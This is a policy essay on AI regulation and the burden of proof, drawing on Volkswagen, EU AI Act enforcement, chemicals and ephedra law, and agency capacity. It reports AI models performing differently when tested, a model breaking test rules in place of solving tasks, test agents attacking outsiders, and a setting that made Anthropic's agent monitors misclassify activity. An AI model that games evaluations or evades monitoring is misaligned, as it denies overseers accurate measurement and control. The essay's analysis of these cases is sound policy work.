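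A regulator could correct for a weak test if it knew how weak the test was. If it could show that the testers had drawn out exactly three quarters of the model's ability, then a model at the legal limit would average only 37.5 successes, and a score of 47 would be enough to prove danger. The dangerous model would reach 47 about two thirds of the time. But to estimate how much of a model's ability the testers drew out, somebody has to try harder on the same model and see how much the score rises. The developer can do that at any time, while a regulator needs access to the model. AI models may also perform differently when they detect a test.

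### How Volkswagen came to admit it

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that passed its official tests but performed quite differently outside them. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on American roads. The council expected to find that strict American rules had made diesels cleaner there than in Europe. The engineers fitted portable instruments to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, then drove all three around California and the Passat to Seattle and back.

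In a laboratory run by the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator, both Volkswagens met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

After the university published the results in May 2014, CARB and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen to explain them. According to the EPA's later notice of violation, the company spent the next year blaming various technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software change meant to solve the problem. CARB tested repaired cars the following spring and found that they still emitted far more than the limit, which none of the company's explanations accounted for.

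Carmakers need the agencies' approval to sell each new year's models in the United States. In 2015 CARB and the EPA made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company had accounted for the results. That August a Volkswagen employee told CARB, against his supervisors' instructions, that the cars treated their exhaust differently during tests, according to the facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. On September 3, 2015, the company formally admitted that its software recognized the official test and ran the emission controls at full strength only then. It later said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

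The approval requirement puts the burden of proof on the carmaker, as a developer-proves rule would put it on an AI developer. Volkswagen could not sell its new diesels while the agencies remained unconvinced. The agencies did not have to show that the company had cheated or work out how the software did it.

A regulator without that power could still have bought the cars and kept testing them, published the results, warned drivers, demanded the software and the engineers' emails, and sued. But American limits applied mainly to results from set laboratory tests, which these cars passed, so high emissions on the road were not enough to prove a violation. To win, the regulator would have had to prove that the cars contained a device for defeating the test, and the best evidence for that was Volkswagen's code and what its employees knew. The regulator might well have won eventually, but in the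 meantime Volkswagen could have sold another year's cars while offering more explanations.

Nobody has shown that a frontier developer has done anything like this, and weak elicitation can usually be explained without dishonesty. But in one respect, Volkswagen's regulators were better placed than an AI regulator would be. The university's engineers could get a Jetta without Volkswagen's permission and drive it anywhere, whereas outsiders cannot get an unreleased model that way. After release they can open an account, but if the model is closed, they will be testing the filtered public version on the developer's computers and under its terms of use.

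### Powers to obtain the evidence

If the state must carry the burden of proof without an approval requirement, it needs other ways to get evidence. The simplest is to legally require developers to hand over documents such as test logs, earlier drafts of system cards and unpublished test results. These would expose a company that ran 20 tests and reported only the best one. California already requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But developers can only hand over records that exist, and one that never tried hard to draw out a dangerous ability will have no evidence of it. A legislature can solve this by letting an agency order new tests, as American chemicals law does.

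Inspection lets officials see for themselves how a company works. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and requires operators to give them the same access as regular employees. Bank examiners also work on-site. An American company can often insist on a warrant, as the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace inspections. The agency can get one without suspecting a particular violation if it has a reasonable general plan for choosing which workplaces to visit.

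So far, outsiders have inspected AI developers only by invitation. In what Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found that changing a single setting could make the systems misclassify an agent's activity, so that they were much less likely to check it. METR thought nobody would have spotted this without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses.

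The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows the limits of access by invitation. METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days that summer. They could request more records, and did, but they could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a duty on the developer to explain any refusal of access. All of this remains voluntary, so a company can decline terms it dislikes.

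The European Union has gone furthest toward compelling developers to provide evidence, and since August its AI Office has been able to test models itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has obtained aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the board of national representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

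The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted two weeks before the powers took effect. The regulation takes away most of the choices that developers make in voluntary testing:

- The Commission specifies the access it needs, which can include the model's weights, the systems that host it and everything that the company's own employees can reach.
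- It sets the deadline and can specify how fast the system must respond and how many requests it must handle, so a developer cannot slow an evaluation with low caps.
- Its testers can inspect and change the model's internal state as it runs, which gives them more ways to draw out its abilities.
- It picks the experts, and has to consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months.

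The rule about contracts may be awkward in practice, because the people with the most experience testing unreleased models gained it through agreements with the developers. However, the regulation only requires the Commission to take such ties into account.

Under *Article 101* of the Act, a company that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its turnover, the same maximum as for breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. The same maximum applies to a company that intentionally or negligently gives incomplete or misleading information.

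A fine punishes a refusal but produces no evidence. If a developer paid it and still withheld the model, a regulator with the burden of proof would be no closer to proving danger, unless the statute also let a court draw an adverse inference from the refusal. Volkswagen's regulators had more leverage, because the company lost sales every month it stayed silent. *Article 93* gives the Commission similar leverage by letting it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that on September 11 a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of a recall when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents.

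The AI Office started by requesting documents. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for the providers of the most advanced models. The Commission's technology chief said these covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Three months later, the office was still gathering advice on embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27 for a workshop in January 2027, asks experts what access evaluators should have, for how long, and on what grounds a company might redact their reports.

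### The developers' reasons for keeping control

Developers have good reasons to be careful about who sees their models and training methods, and one is to protect trade secrets. An evaluator with an employee's access may learn which methods worked and which failed, sometimes by accident, from an overheard conversation or a nearby screen. A confidentiality agreement can stop evaluators from copying documents, but they will still remember how a rival's engineers solved a problem. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions. The concern isn't purely selfish, because a method that speeds up a careful developer would also speed up a careless one.

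Other industries have ways to protect confidential information that outsiders need to see. Charnock and colleagues describe patent cases in which the other side's experts read source code on a locked-down computer and leave without a copy, and European bank inspections in which the inspectors work from a secured room. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less likely to leak secrets than an employee, who may be free to leave for a competitor. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and tells only the researchers directly involved about unreleased models, which they refer to by code names.

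The security argument is harder to answer. A thief who obtained a frontier model's weights could run it without any safeguards, so each additional copy or password adds risk. Evaluators are smaller than the companies they test, and they are targets too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A government office that held the weights of several companies' models would be an even more attractive target. This is a strong reason for evaluators to work at the developer's site on the developer's machines, as they already do in embedded assessments.

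Security and independence can conflict, however. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers log what evaluators do, so that they can notice and cut off improper access. The EU's regulation lets the Commission make a provider switch off logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer needs to see what an evaluator is doing to catch a leak, but if it sees every question, it learns what the regulator suspects and could prepare the model for the next round. A possible compromise is for a third party to keep the logs and open them only if somebody suspects a leak.

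Developers also worry about legal exposure. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court might do the same with an evaluator's notes. While assessments are voluntary, a company that agrees to one takes on a legal risk that its more secretive competitors avoid. This is a reason to make access compulsory for all developers, though companies seldom draw that conclusion.

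A developer acting in good faith may also be unable to say how dangerous its model is, because nobody can yet tell. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR concluded that it would need harder tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities using tests alone.

METR tried to estimate the longest software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The model often broke the rules of the test instead of solving the problem. When METR counted those attempts as failures, the estimate was about 11 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours, which is beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. METR did not consider any of its figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and on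 the general trend in AI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

A company that honestly does not know whether its model is dangerous isn't hiding anything by saying so, and fining it for that would be unfair. But its honesty does not settle who should lose when nobody knows. If the regulator must prove danger, the developer may release the model whether it was unable to find out or never tried. An outsider can seldom tell which happened without seeing how the developer ran its tests, so a developer that relies on good-faith ignorance has a reason to let the state inspect its testing.

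### What developer control does to the four arguments

A company that holds all the evidence is still entitled to due process, including the right to know what the state accuses it of and to answer before a neutral decision-maker. With compulsory access, due process has to cover more, since a company may want to challenge the scope of a search or the independence of an expert. EU providers, for example, can object to the experts that the Commission appoints.

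Developer control over testing also does little to weaken the general-purpose argument. No laboratory test can establish who will use a model or for what, so Howard's point that a developer can't certify a model for every purpose holds whoever runs the tests. The developer's control does weaken a narrower version of the argument, because the best record of a closed model's misuse is in the developer's logs. A policy of prosecuting users therefore needs a power to demand information almost as much as a policy of testing models does.

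Critics who question regulators' competence are right that regulators know less about models than the people who build them, but this is partly because of decisions the builders make. A single outsider with three weeks of good access found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that Anthropic did not know about. Critics can't fairly cite regulators' ignorance as a reason to deny them the access that would reduce it. Critics also argue that officials will misread what they see and block good models by mistake. Access doesn't answer that objection, since METR's specialists had far more information about Anthropic than most officials will ever have and still reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

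Developer control of the tests weakens the argument from speculation most. When critics say that there is no evidence of danger, the strength of that claim depends on how hard anyone looked, with which version of the model and for how long. If a model scores 49 out of 100 on a careful test, that is fairly good evidence against a true rate of 65 percent. If the quality of the test is unknown, the true rate could still be 65 percent, because a test that draws out only three quarters of the model's ability would give about the same score. But a poor test does not show that the model is dangerous either, and critics are right that a regulator with no other evidence should lose. Their case is weaker if they also oppose giving the regulator the power to run a better test.

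## Giving the regulator the means to prove a case

An agency can use the power to run a better test only if it has the people, computers and money to do so. Critics of licensing doubt that any government agency has these resources, and conclude that officials should not decide which models reach the market. This argument is a more precise version of the complaint that regulators lack competence.

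### Why critics doubt the gatekeeper

A licensing agency would have to write criteria, judge applications, watch for violations and withdraw licenses. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) doubt that the government could hire, train and keep enough technical staff to do this. Developers update their models constantly, so the agency would have to decide which changes need a new license. It might also face more applications every year, because cheaper training methods let small models match large ones.

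Guha and colleagues treat the FDA as the closest existing equivalent to an AI licensing agency. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, 221 of them in 2023. Each device does a narrow medical job, yet the FDA was still working out how much a manufacturer could change one without seeking approval again. A frontier model does far more things and changes more often.

In his 2025 framework, Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough, and he also objects to one on political grounds. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center at Stanford, argues that rules on the use of AI are workable but rules on its development are not. It argues that no single government can limit what AI is able to do, because dozens of countries and hundreds of institutions do frontier research.

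The critics disagree about how large the regulator's job would be. Guha and colleagues worry about a flood of applications, but Ball thinks regulators can keep track of frontier development "without a massive near-term boost in state capacity", because so few firms do it. His point is persuasive as long as the law covers only those firms.

Guha and colleagues do not conclude that the state should carry the burden of proof either. Stanford HAI's summary of their work, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, says that licensing would need a dedicated agency and standards that could take years to establish, but that many of the same problems affect registration, disclosure and audits.

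### Whether a weak agency could build a case

When a developer must prove that its model is safe, it designs the tests, pays for them and writes up the results, and officials look for flaws. If the regulator must prove that the model is dangerous, officials have to choose the tasks, get the model to show what it can do, run enough trials to rule out chance, and defend all of it against the company's experts. An agency that cannot review a developer's file well is even less likely to be able to produce one of its own. On this view, regulators' limited capacity is a reason not to make them prove danger, although critics cite it as a reason to do so.

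Critics can reply that a regulator with the burden of proof needs to pursue only a few models, while a licensing agency must review them all, but the regulator also has to find out which models to pursue. Suppose a review takes 10 months of one person's work, building a case takes 100, and developers release 50 models a year. Licensing then takes 500 staff-months a year, and a regulator that brings two cases spends 200 on them. If the regulator also spends four staff-months on a quick check of each model, the checks add 200, and its workload equals the licensing agency's once it brings three cases.

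They can also say that an understaffed licensing agency holds up good models, whereas an understaffed prosecutor leaves bad ones on the market. Someone who thinks nearly all models are harmless can reasonably prefer the second failure. But that preference depends on a judgment about which mistake is worse, and the agency's weakness does not settle that.

More money can also reduce the first failure. The FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review new drugs between 1986 and 1992, according to figures that Guha and colleagues cite. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and by 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months. The faster reviews may have had a drawback, since researchers found that the FDA had also come to rely on less evidence.

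### The chemicals law of 1976

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 after five years of debate and a series of compromises. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* recounts that the act gave the EPA broad authority, on paper, to gather information and require tests. But a company did not have to test a new chemical before submitting it for review unless the EPA had already issued a rule requiring tests. To issue such a rule, the agency had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to it in substantial quantities. For a chemical with limited known exposure, the EPA therefore needed evidence of risk before it could require the tests that would provide it.

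The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has documented the results in decades of reviews. Its *Toxic Substances* (1990) reported that, fourteen years after the law passed, officials had selected for testing less than 1 percent of the more than 60,000 chemicals on the EPA's list. The agency had complete test data for six and had not finished assessing those.

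Restrictions were just as rare. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) counted nine chemicals that the EPA had regulated since 1976 and blamed high legal standards. Later reports counted only chemicals already on the market and found five. Congress itself had ordered the restrictions on one of the five, the industrial chemicals called PCBs. EPA officials told GAO in 2006 that the standard for proving unreasonable risk was so high that it generally discouraged them from trying to restrict chemicals. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013) still lists only five, out of tens of thousands.

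These counts partly overstate the law's failure. Most chemicals may be safe enough to leave alone, and the EPA preferred to use other environmental laws where it could. But only six chemicals had complete test data, so the EPA could not have known how many of the others were safe.

Asbestos was already a known cause of lung cancer when the EPA, after ten years of work, issued a rule in 1989 to phase out most uses. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule because the agency had not supported it with "substantial evidence", as GAO's *Chemical Regulation* explained in 2009. The statute required the EPA to show that the risk was unreasonable after weighing costs and benefits, and that it had chosen the least burdensome way to reduce it, so proving that asbestos kills people was not enough. An AI statute could produce the same result if it required a regulator to prove both that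 a model was dangerous and that no milder remedy would work.

Congress reformed the law in June 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first showing a risk, and it no longer has to find the least burdensome remedy. It must also decide on every new chemical before sale and restrict any chemical it has too little information about. For chemicals already on the market, the agency still has to establish the risk. In 2024, 33 years after losing in court, it used the new powers to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

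Stronger powers did not give the EPA enough staff. *GAO Report Finds Workforce Planning Gaps Contributed to EPA's Missed TSCA Deadlines* (2023), by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, summarizes a later federal review. The agency missed Congress's deadlines for chemical reviews partly because it had not planned for the staff it needed. This supports Guha and colleagues' worry about hiring. But the EPA restricted far fewer chemicals under the old law, which required less work from its staff but stronger evidence.

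### Ephedra, from first reports to final ruling

Ephedra, a plant stimulant, came up earlier as the main test of the 1994 supplement law, which makes the government prove that a product is unsafe. Manufacturers promoted it in the 1980s and 1990s for weight loss and athletic performance. Department of Justice's *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*, the government's 2007 brief to the Supreme Court, gives most of the history:

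- During the 1990s the FDA received numerous reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths among users.
- In 1997 it proposed warning labels and limits on the dose. GAO urged further investigation, and the agency withdrew part of the proposal.
- By the end of the investigation, the FDA had about 19,000 reports of harm and more than 48,000 public comments.
- In 2004, after seven years, it banned ephedra supplements at every dose. The ban took effect on April 12, according to New Hope Network's *Appeals Court Rules for FDA in Ephedra Ban* (2006).
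- In 2005 a federal judge in Utah ruled against the ban in a suit by a manufacturer, Nutraceutical.
- On August 17, 2006, an appeals court reversed that ruling and upheld the ban.

The ban was the FDA's first on a dietary supplement. Nine years passed between the first proposal and the appeal ruling, more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed.

The FDA had many reports of injuries but few good clinical trials, because manufacturers did not have to test their products. By the time the agency wanted trials, it had received so many reports of deaths that it thought sponsoring one would be unethical. An AI regulator faces a similar obstacle with biological weapons.

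The companies also held evidence that the agency lacked. Metabolife, a leading seller, told the FDA in 1998 that no customer had ever notified it of a serious injury. In 2002, while the Justice Department was investigating, the company handed over more than 13,000 complaints. Supplement makers had no general duty to report serious injuries until Congress created one in 2006.

To fill the gap, the FDA commissioned a pharmacologist, Mario Inchiosa, to estimate the effect of low doses from published data on epinephrine, a closely related substance. He concluded that even 9 milligrams a day might be dangerous. The Utah judge dismissed his estimate as a hypothetical mathematical model. She also held that the government had to prove harm with affirmative evidence and could not win by saying that nobody had found a safe dose. The appeals court accepted the estimate because Inchiosa had used peer-reviewed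 data and ordinary principles of pharmacology. It found that the FDA had shown that ephedra more likely than not posed an unreasonable risk at any dose.

Supporters of the regulator-proves rule can fairly point out that the state won its case against ephedra on the ordinary civil standard, using indirect evidence and cautious assumptions. An AI regulator could hope to do the same with substitute tasks. But people kept buying ephedra throughout the investigation. Ephedra was also the same substance in 2004 as in 1997, so the evidence still applied. A regulator that took seven years to investigate an AI model would finish long after the developer had replaced it.

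### What the agencies have now

The American body that tests frontier models began as the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists 17 tasks from the president's AI plan, including voluntary standards, security research, national-security testing and analysis of foreign competition. CAISSI's six teams cover agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, hacking, frontier models, and partnerships. None of the teams was hiring when CAISSI last updated the page, on September 30.

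Companies let CAISI test their models voluntarily, and nobody has to act on what it finds. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year government loan.

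CAISSI has problems besides funding. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor resigned within months, and CAISSI has had no permanent leader since. In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models. Later that month CAISSI had only a peripheral role when the government used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline, although it seems to have tested the model days before.

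The White House also plans to move three of CAISSI's senior officials onto its own staff, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some observers hope this will bring CAISSI more influence and money. But it creates a problem for a regulator that has to prove its case, because a company could argue that a test result reflected the president's wishes. That argument becomes more plausible as the White House gains more control over what CAISSI publishes.

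Congress has considered larger budgets for CAISSI. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year, ten times the present appropriation. A narrower bill that a House committee approved in June would authorize $20 million. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He admitted that nobody yet knew how much CAISSI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISSI could hire. Even if Congress authorized the larger sum, it would still have to appropriate the money each year.

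The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much better equipped. It reports £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of government computing resources. It tests models before and after release for hacking ability, safeguards, human control and whether they could do their own AI research. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic have listed several weaknesses that AISI found in their recent models and none that CAISI found. AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government, but it has no regulatory powers. Its budget also doesn't guarantee competence. In July, its own test agents attacked outsiders for three days before anyone noticed.

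The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. Shortly before those powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission has been hiring, and the trade outlet Forkast reports a total of roughly 165. The office's staff also enforce rules on AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and on systems that companies build with their own general-purpose models. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports them.

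Several observers think the office is still too small. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Lawfare cites, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for general-purpose models alone. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wants 200 people in the safety and compliance units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

| | Money | Staff | Power to demand evidence |
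|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | About $15 million in 2026 | Less than a third of AISI's | None |
| AISI (UK) | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | None |
| AI Office (EU) | Part of the Commission's budget | About 165, a minority on safety | Documents, access to models, fines |

None of the three is ready to prove difficult cases regularly. By the earlier calculation, a trial large enough to show whether a model doubles novices' success at laboratory biology would need about 700 participants. CAISSI seems unlikely to run one for a single model, let alone for every release. It could more easily prove a case about hacking, where the tests are automated.

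The capacity argument describes the American government accurately, but Congress sets CAISSI's budget and can change it. Bullock agrees with the critics that the government lacks capacity, but he concludes that Congress should start building it immediately, because expertise takes more than a few months to develop. He argues that only the federal government could manage the response if AI turns out to threaten national security within the next few years. Critics can answer that money won't fix slow procedures or political interference, and the dismissal of a well-qualified director after four days supports them. But that dismissal would have damaged an agency that had to prove danger just as badly as one that issued licenses.

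### Paying outsiders to do the testing

Governments can use experts they do not employ. In October Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on chemistry with both useful and harmful applications. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right. The best got roughly 67 percent. Models also often answered questions that they had identified as potentially dangerous.

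A contractor can therefore give a small agency a test that it might not have built alone, and the agency can keep the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. But this was the first benchmark from an agreement announced 20 months earlier, and answering chemistry questions correctly does not prove that a model can help a novice make a weapon. The contractor may also lack independence. Meta, which builds frontier models itself, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. If Scale's benchmark made a rival of Meta look dangerous, the rival's lawyers would certainly cite Meta's stake to challenge the result.

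In a second arrangement, developers hire independent evaluators and the regulator reads their reports. Illinois has chosen this for its annual audits. Bullock expects these audits to grow lenient, because auditors who ask awkward questions will lose customers to less demanding competitors. The main remaining deterrent to hiring an auditor who approves everything would be the risk of being sued after a disaster.

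Good experimental evidence supports this worry. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they inspected then cut their pollution.

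The same changes could work for AI. A state could charge each frontier developer a fee, put the money in a common fund and assign the evaluators itself. But random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organizations can test a frontier model well, and many of those already work with the developers.

Bullock's own remedy is federal licensing of auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest, minimum standards for an audit and the threat of losing the license. To illustrate his argument, suppose a lenient report earns an auditor an extra $1 million in future business, and the regulator rechecks one report in ten. If a recheck always exposes leniency, the license must be worth more than $10 million to the auditor for honesty to be more profitable. If a recheck exposes leniency only half the time, the license must be worth more than $20 million. A weak AI test is hard to expose,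 because an auditor who did not try hard to draw out a model's abilities gets much the same result as one who tried and found nothing.

Ball would let several government-authorized private certifiers compete. Developers could choose whether to join one, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. His proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract developers. But the legal protection also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to a developer, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw a certifier's authorization, and its developers would probably have to lose their protection at the same time.

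The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries instead that auditors under the Obernolte-Trahan draft would have reasons to audit aggressively, which would push developers to block lawful speech. How strict auditors are depends on whether they are more afraid of losing a license or a client, so Bullock and Cato could each be right about a different statute.

Outside evaluators can reduce the amount of testing an agency must do, but the government still has to write the standards, recheck reports and defend the evidence in court. Bullock admits that his plan relies on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical about AI safety. If a licensed auditor reported that a model was dangerous and the department did nothing, nobody would bring a case, so the burden of proof would not matter.

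## Stopping a model with notice, reasons and a hearing

A government can also make the opposite mistake and stop a model without justifying the decision to anyone. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter, and that night the company switched off its two newest models for every customer in the world. Critics of licensing have long warned of orders like this one. They want notice, reasons and a fair hearing before a model is stopped, and many would require the government to prove there that the model is dangerous.

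### Where the due-process argument comes from

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and courts apply this to companies as well as people. Before it acts, the government must normally explain its case against those affected and let them respond to an impartial decision-maker.

The most direct American rule about the burden of proof is in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs federal agencies. It places the burden on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise. In *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court applied this rule to coal miners claiming benefits for black lung disease. The Labor Department had let a miner win when the evidence on both sides was evenly balanced. The Court held that "burden of proof" in the APA means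 the duty to convince, so the miners, who were asking for the order, had to lose when the evidence was evenly balanced.

An agency that wants to force a released model off the market is also asking for an order, so under *Greenwich Collieries* it would have to convince the decision-maker. But if Congress required licenses, the same rule would put that burden on the developer, because the APA treats the grant of a license as an order and the developer would be asking for it. The rule therefore doesn't settle whether Congress should require approval before release or allow release until someone objects. It also applies only to formal hearings, in which an agency must decide on the record, and Congress can override it.

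The constitutional test is more flexible. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped a man's disability payments after an exchange of letters and forms, and offered him a hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the payments, the government's interest in a cheap and quick procedure, and the risk of a wrong decision, including how far extra safeguards would reduce it. He lost, largely because the decision depended on medical reports that he could answer in writing. Much of the evidence about a model would also be in writing, so a regulator might satisfy the test by sending the developer its findings and considering the reply before stopping the model, with a full hearing later.

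*Mathews* gives little support to the argument that the Constitution puts the burden of proof on the state. About a week later, in *Lavine v. Milne* (1976), the Court wrote that outside criminal law, the question of which side bears the burden of persuasion is "normally not an issue of federal constitutional moment". It has made exceptions where a person could lose a great deal, as in psychiatric commitment. A company waiting to sell a product has a weaker claim to an exception, and drug makers have had to prove safety since 1938.

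### If a model is speech

The constitutional case is much stronger if a model counts as speech. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court struck down a California procedure that made taxpayers prove they had not advocated overthrowing the government. The justices reasoned that people who must prove their speech lawful will avoid saying anything close to unlawful.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) extended this reasoning to licensing. Maryland made theaters submit every film to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without doing so. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but it convicted him anyway. The Court reversed the conviction and set three conditions for any such scheme:

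- The censor must carry the burden of proving that the film is unprotected.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue the license or go to court to stop the film.
- The court must then decide promptly.

A rule requiring developers to prove their models safe would fail the first condition, and would probably also fail the second if release had to wait for anything as slow as the novices' biology trial.

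The Cato Institute argues that AI tools are speech because they reflect their developers' views and choices and give users new ways to express themselves. It wants Congress to restrict export controls, emergency declarations and other powers that would let one official suppress a whole model. The government would answer that a rule about hacking or pathogens concerns what a model can do, whatever opinions it expresses. The Supreme Court does not require *Freedman*'s safeguards for every permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it let a city require permits for large park events without them because the permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say.

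Courts have not settled which side is right. The closest precedent also involved export controls. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a license to publish the source code of an encryption program. The panel held that the code was expression and that the licensing system lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules and the full court never ruled. In 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but gave it less protection because it also makes computers do things.

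This reasoning fits model weights less well than source code, because programmers read source code to learn one another's ideas and nobody reads weights that way. Whether a model's output is speech is a separate question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a wrongful-death suit over a chatbot, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her view. A developer who sued over a license requirement today could not know whether *Freedman* would apply.

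### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5, the public version, had filters to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, report, citing a person close to the company, that the government tested Fable 5 in advance and approved its release.

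The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

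Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but had received only verbal evidence of it. By its account, a demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, and that applying the standard used for Fable 5 to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

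### What the government said

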